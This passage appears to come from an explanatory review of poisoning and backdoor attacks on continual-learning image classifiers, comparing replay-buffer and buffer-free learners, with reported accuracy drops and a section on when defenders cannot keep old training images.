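A replay buffer gives an attacker another thing to tamper with. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an insider who controls only which stored images the network replays. The insider can't alter the images, labels or model, and must keep the number of replayed images fixed and the class mix close to normal in case someone checks the logs. The attack shifts replay towards classes chosen to cause the most forgetting, so the network rehearses the others less.

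With 500 stored images on CIFAR-10, the less conspicuous version of the attack cut the final accuracy of plain replay from 50.4% to 29.3%. ER-ACE, a replay method that partly separates the losses on old and new classes, fell from 65.2% to 34.2%. DER++, which combines replay with distillation, fell from 64.0% to 33.1%, so adding old outputs to the buffer didn't prevent the drop.

The reason the attack works so well is not entirely clear. Sharshar and colleagues state that without information about which classes to favour, their method reduces to normal sampling and does no harm. In their ablation, however, the attack still cut ER-ACE's accuracy from 65.21% to 45.07% with that preference switched off. Some of the damage may therefore come from another part of the altered sampler.

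A learner with no buffer is immune to this attack, but other attacks work on learners with or without a buffer. One example is a backdoor, which makes the network misclassify any input that contains a chosen trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) presents backdoors designed to survive later training in both regularisation-based and replay-based methods.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, attack tasks that the network hasn't learned yet. In their simplest example, the network trains on pictures of the digit 2 labelled as 9 before it sees any real 9s. Other versions use PGD to alter the images so that the network's protection against forgetting resists the changes the next task requires. They report that three methods are highly vulnerable, including ER-ACE and iCaRL, which both store images.

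Neither kind of learner has been shown to be safer. Each attack assumes a different kind of access, and the experiment that tried the same attack on both ensured that the replay buffer stayed clean. These studies also measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how poisoning affects a network's resistance to adversarial examples.

### When storing nothing is a real requirement

A defender must train without the old images if they were never available, as with a pre-trained model released without its data. The same is true if a contract, a promise to the people in the images or a privacy rule requires deleting the images but allows keeping the model. If the rule also covers what the model reveals, deleting the images isn't enough, and the defender may have to measure the leakage or retrain the model without them. A device that trains on large images may also have no room for a replay buffer.

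None of this applies to an organisation that has lawfully kept its training images and wants to patch its model against a new attack, because it can rerun the old attacks on those images.
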